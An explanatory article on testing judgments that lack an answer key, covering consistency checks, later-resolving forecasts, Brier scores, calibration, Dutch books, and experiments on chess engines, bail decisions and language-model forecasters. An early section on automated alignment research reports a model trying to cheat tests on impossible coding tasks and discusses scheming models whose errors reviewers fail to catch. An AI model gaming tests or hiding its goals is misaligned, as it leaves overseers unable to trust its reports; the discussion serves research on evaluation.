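# Testing judgments that have no answer key: consistency checks and forecasts that resolve later

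## Why some judgments cannot be marked, and two substitutes for an answer key

Most tests of judgment depend on an answer key. A teacher marking an arithmetic paper already has the right answers, and so does a researcher who scores a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) on old medical exams. The right answer to a question is its *ground truth*, whether or not anyone knows it yet. An *answer key* is ground truth that the experimenter has when the experiment runs.

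Many judgments that people want to check have no answer key, and researchers have two main substitutes for one. A *consistency check* puts related questions to the same judge, human or machine, and tests whether the answers can all be right together. A *later-resolving question* is one that nobody can answer when the experimenter asks it, but it has a stated date and rule for settling it, so the experimenter can mark the answers later. How useful either substitute is depends partly on why the answer key is missing.

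### Three reasons for a missing key

Sometimes the judge is better than anyone who could mark its judgments. The chess program Leela Chess Zero gives every position a number that estimates the game's result. It plays well above human strength, so a grandmaster who disagrees with the number is probably wrong. People can check that the program wins its games, but Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that winning shows strength over a whole game and does not reveal mistakes in single evaluations.

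A forecast of next year's election has a different problem. It will be easy to mark, but only once the results are in. The delay is a nuisance for people who build forecasting models, because they want to know how good a model is now and may well have replaced it by election day.

Some judgments cannot be settled by any outcome, however long we wait. Suppose a developer argues that a new AI system is safe to release because it behaved honestly in thousands of tests. Ten years without an incident would not show that the argument was sound, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and the system may never have encountered the situation in which it would misbehave. A disaster would show that the conclusion was false, but not which step of the argument failed.

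Waiting cures only the election.

### Why this matters for alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One popular plan is to give AI agents a growing share of this research, with each generation helping to establish that the next is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

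The paper's argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, and experts agree on what counts as success. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria but may still be easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though they cannot say exactly what makes it one. In what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, people's judgments of the work are also systematically wrong, so asking more reviewers does not cancel out the errors. One example is deciding how much we can infer about tomorrow's model from an honesty test on today's. Another is combining many pieces of evidence into one probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own).

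Bowkis and colleagues think that when judgments have no answer key, training agents on expert approval is a poor substitute for training them on correctness, because of a selection effect. If an agent makes two kinds of mistake equally often, one that reviewers always catch and one that they never catch, training on the reviewers' verdicts removes only the first kind. Approval rises to 100%, but half of the original mistakes remain. Real reviewers are less consistent than this, but the errors that survive training are still concentrated among the kinds they are worst at catching.

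According to the paper, other differences between agents and people make the problem worse. Agents may make mistakes that no human colleague would make, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. They may rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Their errors may also be correlated. For example, ten papers that each suggest a model is safe are weaker evidence than they seem if they all rest on the same unproven assumption about how models work.

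Scientists have usually recovered from shared errors of judgment by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light, but physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and theoretical work. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this process, because they might discover that a safety assessment was overconfident only by releasing a dangerous system.

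The paper relies mostly on argument and measures little itself. It cites developers' own figures, for instance that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases when its coding task was impossible, but it also says that reviewers can currently catch many such errors quite easily. The figures therefore support the claim that models turn in bad work that looks finished, but they do not yet show that reviewers miss it on a large scale.

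Researchers also disagree about how much alignment work is this hard to evaluate. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, thinks that a lot of it resembles normal science, which people have a decent record of evaluating. Chen, Wen and Kirchner give an example that supports this view in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery of the user, and scored the results on benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring procedure). For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could measure success by a benchmark score instead of a reviewer's impression. But someone still has to make a fuzzy judgment about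 whether a model that does well on a deception benchmark is honest in general.

A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the authors' summary of their argument on the forum LessWrong, expects a different failure. The commenter predicts that people will know AI-written research contains errors but not where, and so will discount all of it. Millions of papers might then move opinion no more than thousands of human-written ones would. This seems plausible, and less frightening than false confidence. It is still a problem caused by the lack of an answer key, since readers who could tell the good papers from the bad would not need to discount both.

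### One forecaster, two tests

A forecaster might give a 60% probability that an event will happen by the end of next year and, when asked separately, a 60% probability that it will not.

A probability here is a stated degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the classic way to pin this down, by betting: someone believes in an event to degree 0.6 if 0.60 is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. On this reading a probability describes the forecaster, and two sensible people may hold different ones. (The betting definition also runs into trouble with judgments that never settle. As the encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* observe, a bet on something unverifiable cannot be used to draw out anyone's probability for it.)

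The event will either happen or not, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%. These add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong, though this consistency check cannot identify which. The check can be done immediately, without knowing anything about the event. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) uses a similar example, in which a model gives each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, and notes that a trader could profit from the contradiction by betting against the model.

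Now suppose that the forecaster fixes the contradiction. It could say 60% and 40%, or 5% and 95%. Both pairs pass the check because both are *coherent*, which means that they break no rule of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with an absurd case: a person could be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe and still satisfy every rule of probability. Coherence by itself lacks "an analogue of truth", a standard that ties the numbers to the world.

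The later-resolving question supplies it, a year late. When the event *resolves*, that is, receives a definite answer under the rule written into the question, the experimenter can compute a *Brier score*: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, averaged over the questions. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. For the forecaster's original pair of answers the sum is short:

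If the event happens: [(0.6 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)²] / 2 = (0.16 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.26

If it does not: [(0.6 − 0)² + (0.6 − 1)²] / 2 = (0.36 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.26

It helps to put some alternatives beside it.

| Probability of yes / of no | Passes the consistency check | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | No | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 50% / 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% / 40% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.36 |
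| 95% / 5% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

The contradictory 60/60 forecast scores only 0.01 worse than an even split, whatever happens. The confident, perfectly coherent forecaster in the last row risks a score of about 0.90, and comparing its two answers with each other would not reveal that risk. Even the sensible-looking repair to 60/40 does worse than the original contradiction if the event fails to happen. A judge's answers can therefore become more consistent with each other while becoming less accurate.

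### Why the score rewards candour

The score goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system", studying how to please the scoring method when they should have been studying the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to. (His version adds up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. The usual modern version runs from 0 to 1.)

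A little algebra shows that he found one. Suppose that the forecaster's real probability is *p* and the number it states is *q*. It expects the event to happen with probability *p*, for a score of (1 − *q*)², and to fail with probability 1 − *p*, for a score of *q*². So its expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so it does best by stating what it believes. If it believes 60% and says 60%, its expected score is 0.24; if it says 100% instead, its expected score is 0.40.

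This does not hold for every reasonable-looking score. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, a forecaster who believes 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for claiming to be certain, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. A scoring rule is *proper* if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real probability, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one, as with the Brier score.

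Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who honestly believes something foolish will still score badly, but the score will reflect that belief, undistorted by strategy. The leftover term, *p*(1 − *p*), also affects the score. It is largest for events with a probability near 50%, so a forecaster who took on hard questions can have a worse average than a weaker one who took easy ones. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations.

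### Calibration, and why one outcome is not enough

If the forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and it does not happen, that single outcome is very weak evidence that the forecast was wrong, since events with a 60% chance fail to happen 40% of the time. The usual remedy is to assess many forecasts together. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid described a forecaster as well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events to which he gives a 30% chance occur in the long run.

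*Calibration* of this kind is less demanding than it sounds. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Someone who said 80% on each of the three wet occasions and 10% on each of the seven dry ones would have been miscalibrated, because the 80% events happened every time and the 10% events never did. Yet the second forecaster was closer to the truth on every occasion and has the better Brier score, 0.019 against 0.21 (lower is better). Calibration therefore works better as one diagnostic among several than as a grade.

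Dawid also proved that a coherent forecaster, meaning one who obeys the rules of probability, must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run, however bad his record so far, provided he learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Dawid saw this as a serious difficulty for the theory that rationality amounts to coherence. A coherent forecaster can still be miscalibrated, so testers still need to compare his forecasts with the outcomes.

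That takes time, so researchers often try to save time by *pastcasting*, in which a model forecasts events that have already been settled, using only information from before they happened. Keeping the answer out of the material the model sees is difficult. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of Google's date filter on 393 settled questions. For 41% of them, the filter let through at least one page that directly revealed the answer.

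### What to ask of each method

A good score on either test is evidence only against the errors that could have lowered it. Interpreting any such experiment therefore requires knowing which errors the method could and could not have exposed.

If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to each of two outcomes that can't both happen, a consistency check exposes the contradiction immediately, but it passes any coherent pair of forecasts, even an unreasonable one. A question that resolves later can expose an unreasonable pair, but slowly, and it takes many similar forecasts to tell a bad forecaster from an unlucky one. Which method a tester can use also depends on why there is no answer key. Consistency checks need only related questions whose true answers must fit together, so a tester can try them on a chess evaluation, an election forecast or a safety argument. Questions that resolve later can test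 the election forecast directly. For the safety argument, they can at best test the same judge on neighbouring questions that do resolve, such as how a planned experiment will turn out. Someone must then decide how far skill on those questions carries over to the safety argument, which is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

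## Chess engines and bail decisions: finding errors without knowing the right answer

No grandmaster can grade Leela Chess Zero's evaluations, but anyone who knows the rules of chess can catch some of its mistakes. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board produces an equivalent position, so a change in the evaluation reveals a mistake. Fluri and colleagues built a method on such comparisons and tried it on chess, law and forecasting.

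### The general form

The tester chooses a relation P among questions that a person can verify, for example that two boards show the same position turned around. The tester also needs a relation Q that must then hold among the true answers, in this case that the two positions have equal value. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the questions and y₁, y₂ and so on are their true answers, the rule is

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …).

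The tester has the judge's answers but not the true ones. Q holds for the true answers, so if it fails for the judge's answers, at least one of them is wrong.

A consistency violation doesn't show which answer is wrong, but it does put a minimum on the size of the error. If two positions have the same true value and the engine's evaluations of them differ by 0.5, at least one evaluation is off by 0.25 or more, because no value is less than 0.25 from both. Evaluations that agree can still both be wrong, since an engine can make the same mistake twice.

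Software engineers were the first to face this problem. Many programs have no practical *oracle*, meaning a way to tell whether an output is right. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again, and the distance should be the same. The tester can also run the program on the two halves of the route separately and check that the distances add up to the total. In the paper's small example, these extra runs together exposed a faulty line of code. The swap works only if every connection runs both ways, because one-way streets can make the two distances differ even when the program is correct.

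Engineers have since used metamorphic testing on search engines, compilers and autonomous machinery, according to *Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Towey and colleagues, 2019). Fluri and colleagues present their method as an instance of the technique. They add a focus on questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, not just difficult to check.

### Four checks on a chess engine

Leela's evaluation runs from −1 (the player to move will lose) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (the player to move will win). The engine produces it by searching possible continuations, and each step of the search is called a *node*. The experiments used 400 nodes per position unless stated otherwise, with settings that made the results almost perfectly repeatable.

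Each of the four checks changes the position in a way that should leave its value alone:

- When a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected result. This is the forced-move check.
- Pawns move in one direction only, and castling depends on where the king and rook stand. Without either, the board has no fixed orientation, so rotations and reflections should not matter.
- If White receives Black's set-up and Black receives White's, the player who inherits the better side should inherit its evaluation too. This mirroring check works for any position.
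- An evaluation already assumes best play, so it should hardly move when the engine plays the move it recommends. A little drift is legitimate here, as the end of the game comes nearer, and the researchers did not count it as failure.

Fluri and colleagues ran three of the checks on 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The rotation and reflection checks require positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so for these they generated 200,000 random boards with four pieces a side. The table gives the share of positions in which the two evaluations differed by more than each threshold.

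| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Leela is consistent nearly all the time. A gap above 0.5, a quarter of the scale, appeared on roughly 180 of the 200,000 pawnless boards and after roughly 120 of the 400,000 recommended moves. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the researchers put each pawnless board through seven random transformations and recorded the largest gap, which gave each board more chances to show an inconsistency.

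Some of the rare failures are severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had made the move, Leela's estimate dropped to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. A person can see from this drop that something went wrong without being stronger than Leela at chess.

### Stronger engines and deliberate searches

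Such failures become rarer as engines improve, but slowly. When the researchers increased Leela's search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, recommended-move gaps above 0.05 fell from 19.5% of positions to 6.5%, and gaps above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. Across the thresholds, failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. The decline is almost a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each doubling of search removes a roughly constant fraction of the remaining failures.

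Rare failures are hard to find by random sampling, so Fluri and colleagues also used an *adversarial* search, which looks for inputs on which the model fails. Their genetic algorithm started from 1,000 random pawnless boards and measured how much rotating each board by 180 degrees changed Leela's evaluation. It favoured the boards whose evaluations changed most, swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations before starting over.

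With Leela at 1,600 nodes and 50,000 boards per search, random sampling found gaps above 0.75 on 0.01% of boards, or about five. Three runs of the genetic algorithm found them on 0.09%, 0.2% and 0.08%, or between about 40 and 100 boards. The paper's headline figure of "up to 9×" more failures matches the first run. The genetic algorithm found fewer small gaps, with about 9% of its boards above 0.05 compared with 15% of the random ones. That isn't a flaw in a search for the worst failures, but it means an adversarial search can't be used to estimate an engine's ordinary failure rate.

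The researchers then tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine. One evaluates positions with a neural network and the other with rules that human experts wrote. The researchers adjusted the amount of search until each version scored about level with Leela over at least 1,000 games. The rule-based version needed to search about fifty times as many nodes as the neural one.

Although the two versions now played equally well, their consistency differed. After a recommended move, the neural version showed gaps above 0.25 in 5.1% of positions and the hand-written version in 1.6%. When the researchers cut the hand-written version back to the same number of nodes as the neural one, it became much the weaker player and was about as inconsistent as its rival or worse. They take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation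 function. It also supports their remark that consistency across engines of different design need not follow playing strength. (The percentages for Stockfish and Leela do not compare directly, since Stockfish reports a win as certain much sooner, which widens its gaps.)

### Is an inconsistent engine a faulty one?

*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) disputes how much such findings matter. The researchers repeated a different set of metamorphic tests, published in 2023, that had found many contradictions in Stockfish when the engine looked only ten half-moves ahead. They found the contradictions again under the same conditions. But on 21,000 positions from real games on the website Lichess, with the engine looking 20 half-moves ahead, contradictions were much less common. For one of the symmetry checks, they almost vanished once the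 researchers ignored differences of less than about a third of a pawn.

They also found that one cause is the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves, which is arbitrary at the start of a search. Turning the board changes this order. Because the engine skips lines of play that look worse than one it has already found, a different order can produce a different estimate. When the researchers forced the same order on both boards, 95% of the differences on random positions disappeared at a depth of ten half-moves. At a depth of 20, only about 10% disappeared completely, or around half if small remaining differences are ignored. They conclude that the behaviour results from how engines search and is not a bug. Fixing it would slow Stockfish down without making it play better.

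This does not affect the logic of the checks, since two different values for one position cannot both be right. The disagreement is about what a chess engine is for. A slightly wrong estimate from an unfinished search is not a fault to a programmer who wants to win games, but it is an error, whatever its cause, to someone who relies on the number itself. Martin and colleagues' complaint about artificial positions applies to the random pawnless boards that Fluri and colleagues used, but not to the 400,000 positions Fluri and colleagues took from master-level games. The rook move that took Black from 68% to 0% would have mattered in play.

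Language models, which are not trained mainly to play chess, very often contradict themselves on the same checks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Even the best model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often wrongly called the rotated position illegal. On four other checks, the models that were more consistent also tended to agree more with Stockfish, and the two rankings differed only in the order of the top two models.

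Hu and colleagues also warn against averaging only the rotated pairs that received two ordinary scores. Some models had very few such pairs, as few as 32 out of 500, so this average hides most of the failures and ranks the models misleadingly.

### Bail and human rights

In chess, the relation between the answers follows from the rules, whereas in law somebody has to argue for it. Reasonable judges disagree about who should get bail, but hardly anyone thinks that having committed more crimes should improve a defendant's chances.

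Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether each should go free on bail. For every suspect they made ten altered records, five worse and five better, by changing the number of past offences or switching the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony, while keeping sex and age the same. Earlier experiments with these data had asked whether the person would reoffend within two years. The researchers changed the question because an extra crime might conceivably lower someone's true risk of reoffending, in which case a lower prediction would be correct. They reasoned that it is always unfair to treat someone more leniently for committing more crimes. The new rule is less likely to count a correct answer as an error, but it is a moral rule instead of a factual one.

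The model contradicted the rule in 78 of the 1,560 cases, or 5%. The paper's main text describes these as refusals of bail that changed when the record got worse, which suggests that 78 suspects would have been granted bail if their records had been worse. The breakdown in the appendix is much milder. The model could also answer that it was undecided, and the 78 include moves from a refusal to "undecided". A worse record turned a refusal into an approval in only three cases, and a better record turned an approval into a refusal in seven. The paper argues that even one such case would be unacceptable in a real court. That seems right, but ten clear reversals in 1,560 cases are weak support for calling the model erratic.

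A low count of violations does not mean the decisions are good, either. A model that refused bail to everybody would have had none. The paper suggests that the model it tested may have done well because each record has only a few entries, so a simple rule is enough for consistency.

Their other legal experiment used a small language model trained on past cases to predict breaches of the European Convention on Human Rights. It takes a list of facts about a case and outputs the probability of a violation. In tests it was right about 82% of the time. The researchers had GPT-3.5 reword one fact in each of 500 cases, then checked by hand that the meaning had not changed.

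When the researchers picked the fact at random, rewording it changed the verdict only in cases that were already close to 50%. They then examined the classifier's internals to find the fact that influenced its decision most, and reworded that one. Half of the "no violation" verdicts flipped, compared with only 7% of the "violation" verdicts. A classifier that was merely fragile would probably have flipped more evenly. The researchers interpreted the difference as a strong bias towards finding violations. As with the genetic algorithm, targeted testing found a weakness that random testing had mostly missed, but this test required access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models usually keep private.

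### Forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

When a model's forecasts violate a consistency check, the violation shows that they are not coherent. The usual conclusion, "at least one answer is wrong", doesn't quite fit forecasts, because the true answer to a question about an election is yes or no, and 60% is never exactly right.

Fluri and colleagues tested the early-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their figures are now of historical interest. They used 380 questions in 1,220 variants and applied four checks. An event and its opposite should have probabilities that add up to 100%. Rewordings of a question should get the same answer. A forecast of the 100-metre world record should not be slower for 2040 than for 2036. The last check uses Bayes' rule, which links four probabilities about two events:

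P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

Both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency, a 40% chance of winning the popular vote, and a 60% chance of winning the popular vote if it wins the presidency. The chance of winning both is then 50% × 60%, or 30%, so the chance of winning the presidency if the party wins the popular vote must be 30/40, or 75%.

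The researchers turned each kind of contradiction into a number between 0 and 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. These are the shares of strong violations:

| Model | Opposites | Rewordings | Change over time | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.6% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 is far more consistent than its predecessor except on Bayes' rule. The authors suggest that complicated checks like this may keep exposing failures as models improve. They may be right, but the last column exaggerates the contrast. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation. For an event and its opposite, the probabilities must add up to more than 20 points above or below 100%. The models also often answered in multiples of 5%, and in unlucky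 cases that rounding alone could produce a gap of 0.04 between the two sides of Bayes' rule.

The checks don't show why a model contradicts itself. When the researchers read GPT-3.5's answers about opposite events, they found that in many of the worst contradictions the model had overlooked the word "not", or had reasoned correctly and then reported the probability of the wrong event. These cases reveal little about whether GPT-3.5 had a sensible picture of the future, but anyone planning to act on its answers would still want to know about them.

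### When a violation is a real error

In software testing, a method is *sound* if every fault it reports is real and *complete* if it finds every fault. Fluri and colleagues chose soundness, so they mostly used rules without exceptions and accepted that they would miss some errors.

Even when a consistency rule is sound, the examples used to test it can be flawed, and rewordings are especially prone to this. One of the paper's sample questions is whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050. One of the rewordings GPT-4 supplied refers to 100 "casualties" instead. Casualties usually include the wounded, so a careful forecaster *should* give the second question a higher probability, but the check would count the difference against the forecaster. The legal rewordings have similar flaws. In the appendix's sample, one version changes "several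 plots" of land to "numerous" plots, and another changes a village to a town. The researchers removed bad rewordings by hand and acknowledge that they may have missed some. A few such errors would hardly explain GPT-3.5's 30.8%, but they matter more as models improve, because false alarms make up a larger share of the remaining violations.

Chance could also cause false alarms, because a model can give different answers to the same question even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. The researchers therefore asked every question three or six times and used the median. As a control, they also asked GPT-3.5 each question four times in exactly the same words. About 6% of these identical sets showed a strong violation, against about 30% for reworded questions, so chance accounts for less than a fifth of GPT-3.5's violations. They didn't run this control on GPT-4, which had a rate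 of 12.5% for reworded questions. If GPT-4 was equally noisy, chance would explain nearly half of its violations.

Whether a purely random contradiction should count as an error is partly a matter of taste. The paper counts it, on the ground that nobody should trust an unstable judge with an important decision. That is reasonable for a user who gets a single answer, but random contradictions are noise to a researcher who wants to know whether wording sways the model.

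### When a pass means little

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites, rewordings and Bayes' rule. The authors warn against treating a clean result as a guarantee of safety. Their checks also assume that a forecast does not change the event it predicts.

A tester can apply only a limited number of rules (Paleka and Sudhir later built a forecasting benchmark with ten). Passing them would be more informative if a model that improved on one check also tended to improve on others that nobody had run. Fluri and colleagues tested this by telling the models to write the opposite of each question first and then answer both together. GPT-4's rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposites, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on rewordings and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule.

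The paper calls this "a small bit of evidence" that improvement on one check does not carry over to others. It is small, because there were only 104 sets of reworded questions and 51 sets for Bayes' rule, so each of those increases amounts to about five sets. With more randomness in GPT-4's answers, the figures for both checks fell after the same instruction, from 14.4% to 9.6% on rewordings and from 74.5% to 62.7% on Bayes' rule. GPT-3.5 got worse on rewordings and better on Bayes' rule. Telling the models to reduce each question to a standard wording before answering brought no clear improvement, even on rewordings, the check it was meant to help with.

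## Measuring inconsistency as a guaranteed betting loss

A tester who checks only a few rules, such as the rule about opposites, will miss contradictions that break other rules. It is also hard to say whether a contradiction about opposites is worse than one about Bayes' rule. To help with both problems, the tester can treat the judge's probabilities as betting prices and work out how much a trader would be guaranteed to win from them.

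### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a forecaster assigns 60% to both an event and its negation, and will buy or sell bets at those prices. A trader sells the forecaster a bet on each for 0.60, where a winning bet pays 1. The trader collects 1.20 and pays out 1, because exactly one bet wins, and so keeps 0.20 whatever happens. A set of bets like this is called a *Dutch book*.

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for any finite collection of events, a trader can construct a Dutch book exactly when the prices are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution fits them all.

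One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If all the prices come from one probability distribution, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution. So does every combination of bets, so no combination can win in every outcome.

We can plot the forecaster's two probabilities as a point on a graph. The true values are (1, 0) if the event happens and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent forecasts are the points on the straight line between these two. The point (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and the direction from it to the nearest point on the line determines the trader's bets. Both probabilities must fall to reach the line, so the trader sells both bets. With more events, the line becomes a many-sided solid, but the trader can still use the direction from any point outside it to find bets that guarantee a profit.

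All this assumes that the forecaster would take either side of a bet priced at its stated probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) call this the fair-price assumption in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. Nobody trades with a language model on these terms, so the profit only measures how badly its answers conflict.

### The avoidable part of the error

Incoherence also reduces accuracy, so it matters even to a forecaster who never bets and might not care about Dutch books. Predd and co-authors proved in 2009 that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof for the Brier score and extends the result to partial repairs.

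The 60/60 forecaster shows how it works. Its two squared errors add up to 0.52 whatever happens, against 0.50 for the nearest coherent forecast, 50/50. The difference, 0.02, is the squared distance between the two forecasts, 0.1² + 0.1². This is Pythagoras' theorem. The shortest route from (0.6, 0.6) to the line of coherent forecasts meets the line at a right angle, so

0.52 = 0.50 + 0.02.

In larger sets of questions, the angle may be wider than a right angle. The improvement can then exceed the squared distance, but never fall below it. The guarantee covers only the nearest coherent forecast, so repairing 60/60 to 60/40 can make the forecast worse.

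A coherent forecast of 90% that an event will happen and 10% that it won't has an error of 1.62 if the event doesn't happen. No other forecast is sure to do better, and the forecaster could have avoided that error only by knowing more about the event. Incoherence measures only the part of the error that a forecaster could remove without learning anything about the world. For the 60/60 forecaster, that part is 0.02 out of 0.52, or about 4%.

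Incoherence is also a poor guide to calibration. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example of a forecaster that contradicts itself every time but is still perfectly calibrated. The forecaster always knows whether an event will happen and gives it a probability of 0% or 100%, but it always gives the negation 50%. If the event happens half the time, both sets of answers match the frequencies, even though the two answers never add up to 100%.

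Averages over many cases are more revealing. If a forecaster's average answers to a question and its negation do not add up to 100%, at least one set of answers must be miscalibrated, since the true frequencies do add up to 100%. Kato uses more elaborate versions of this argument to prove a minimum level of miscalibration without knowing any outcomes. In tests on two sets of data, this minimum ranged from 0.029 to 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. A minimum of zero would not have shown that a predictor was well calibrated.

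### Betting against fifteen models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used de Finetti's theorem to test language models. They needed many questions whose logical relations were beyond dispute, so they wrote questions about stock returns. The model is given a stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary), but not the company's name. It then estimates the probability that the next day's return will fall in a given range.

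The four basic ranges are a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. Combining them in every possible way gives 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. Each question goes to the model in a separate session, as if from a different user, so the model can't see its other answers.

In one especially incoherent case, the model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to a small move in either direction. The first two add up to 78.33%. At those prices, a trader can buy a third of a bet on the fall and a third of a bet on the rise, and sell a third of a bet on a small move in either direction. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps a third of the gap between the prices, or about 0.011.

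With 14 prices, the most profitable combination is rarely so easy to see. Andrews and Sarkar find it with a *linear program*, a standard method for getting the best value of a sum subject to limits that are also sums. Let *pᵢ* be the model's probability for event *i*, and let *bᵢ* be the trader's stake on it, negative for a bet against. Let *Mᵢⱼ* be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it does not. The guaranteed profit is then

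max over stakes *b* of [ min over outcomes *j* of Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*) ],

where the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. The inner part is the trader's profit in the worst outcome, and the program chooses the stakes that make this worst case as good as possible.

The guaranteed loss per unit of stake also equals the smallest change that would make the answers coherent, measured by the answer that has to move furthest. The 60/60 forecaster loses 0.10 per unit of stake, and the smallest such change moves each of its answers by 10 percentage points.

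Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each day. They ran most of their experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model released shortly before that period, so the outcomes could not have been in its training data. Its average guaranteed loss was 0.0021 per unit of stake, so its answers were typically about a fifth of a percentage point from coherence. The loss was at least 0.001 for 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 for six of them. These contradictions are small, but rounding could explain a loss of at most 0.00005.

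GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models compared, which included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, lost 0.199 per unit of stake, nearly a hundred times as much as GPT-OSS-120B. On average, at least one of its 14 answers would have had to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Some of the other models may have learned about the period in training, which could have improved both their coherence and their accuracy, because a model that had memorised the returns would be perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent.

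Since the test needs no outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also ask about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, even though the ten-year forecasts can't be scored until 2035. GPT-OSS-120B's average loss on these questions was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times its loss on questions about the next day's returns.

### Linked questions

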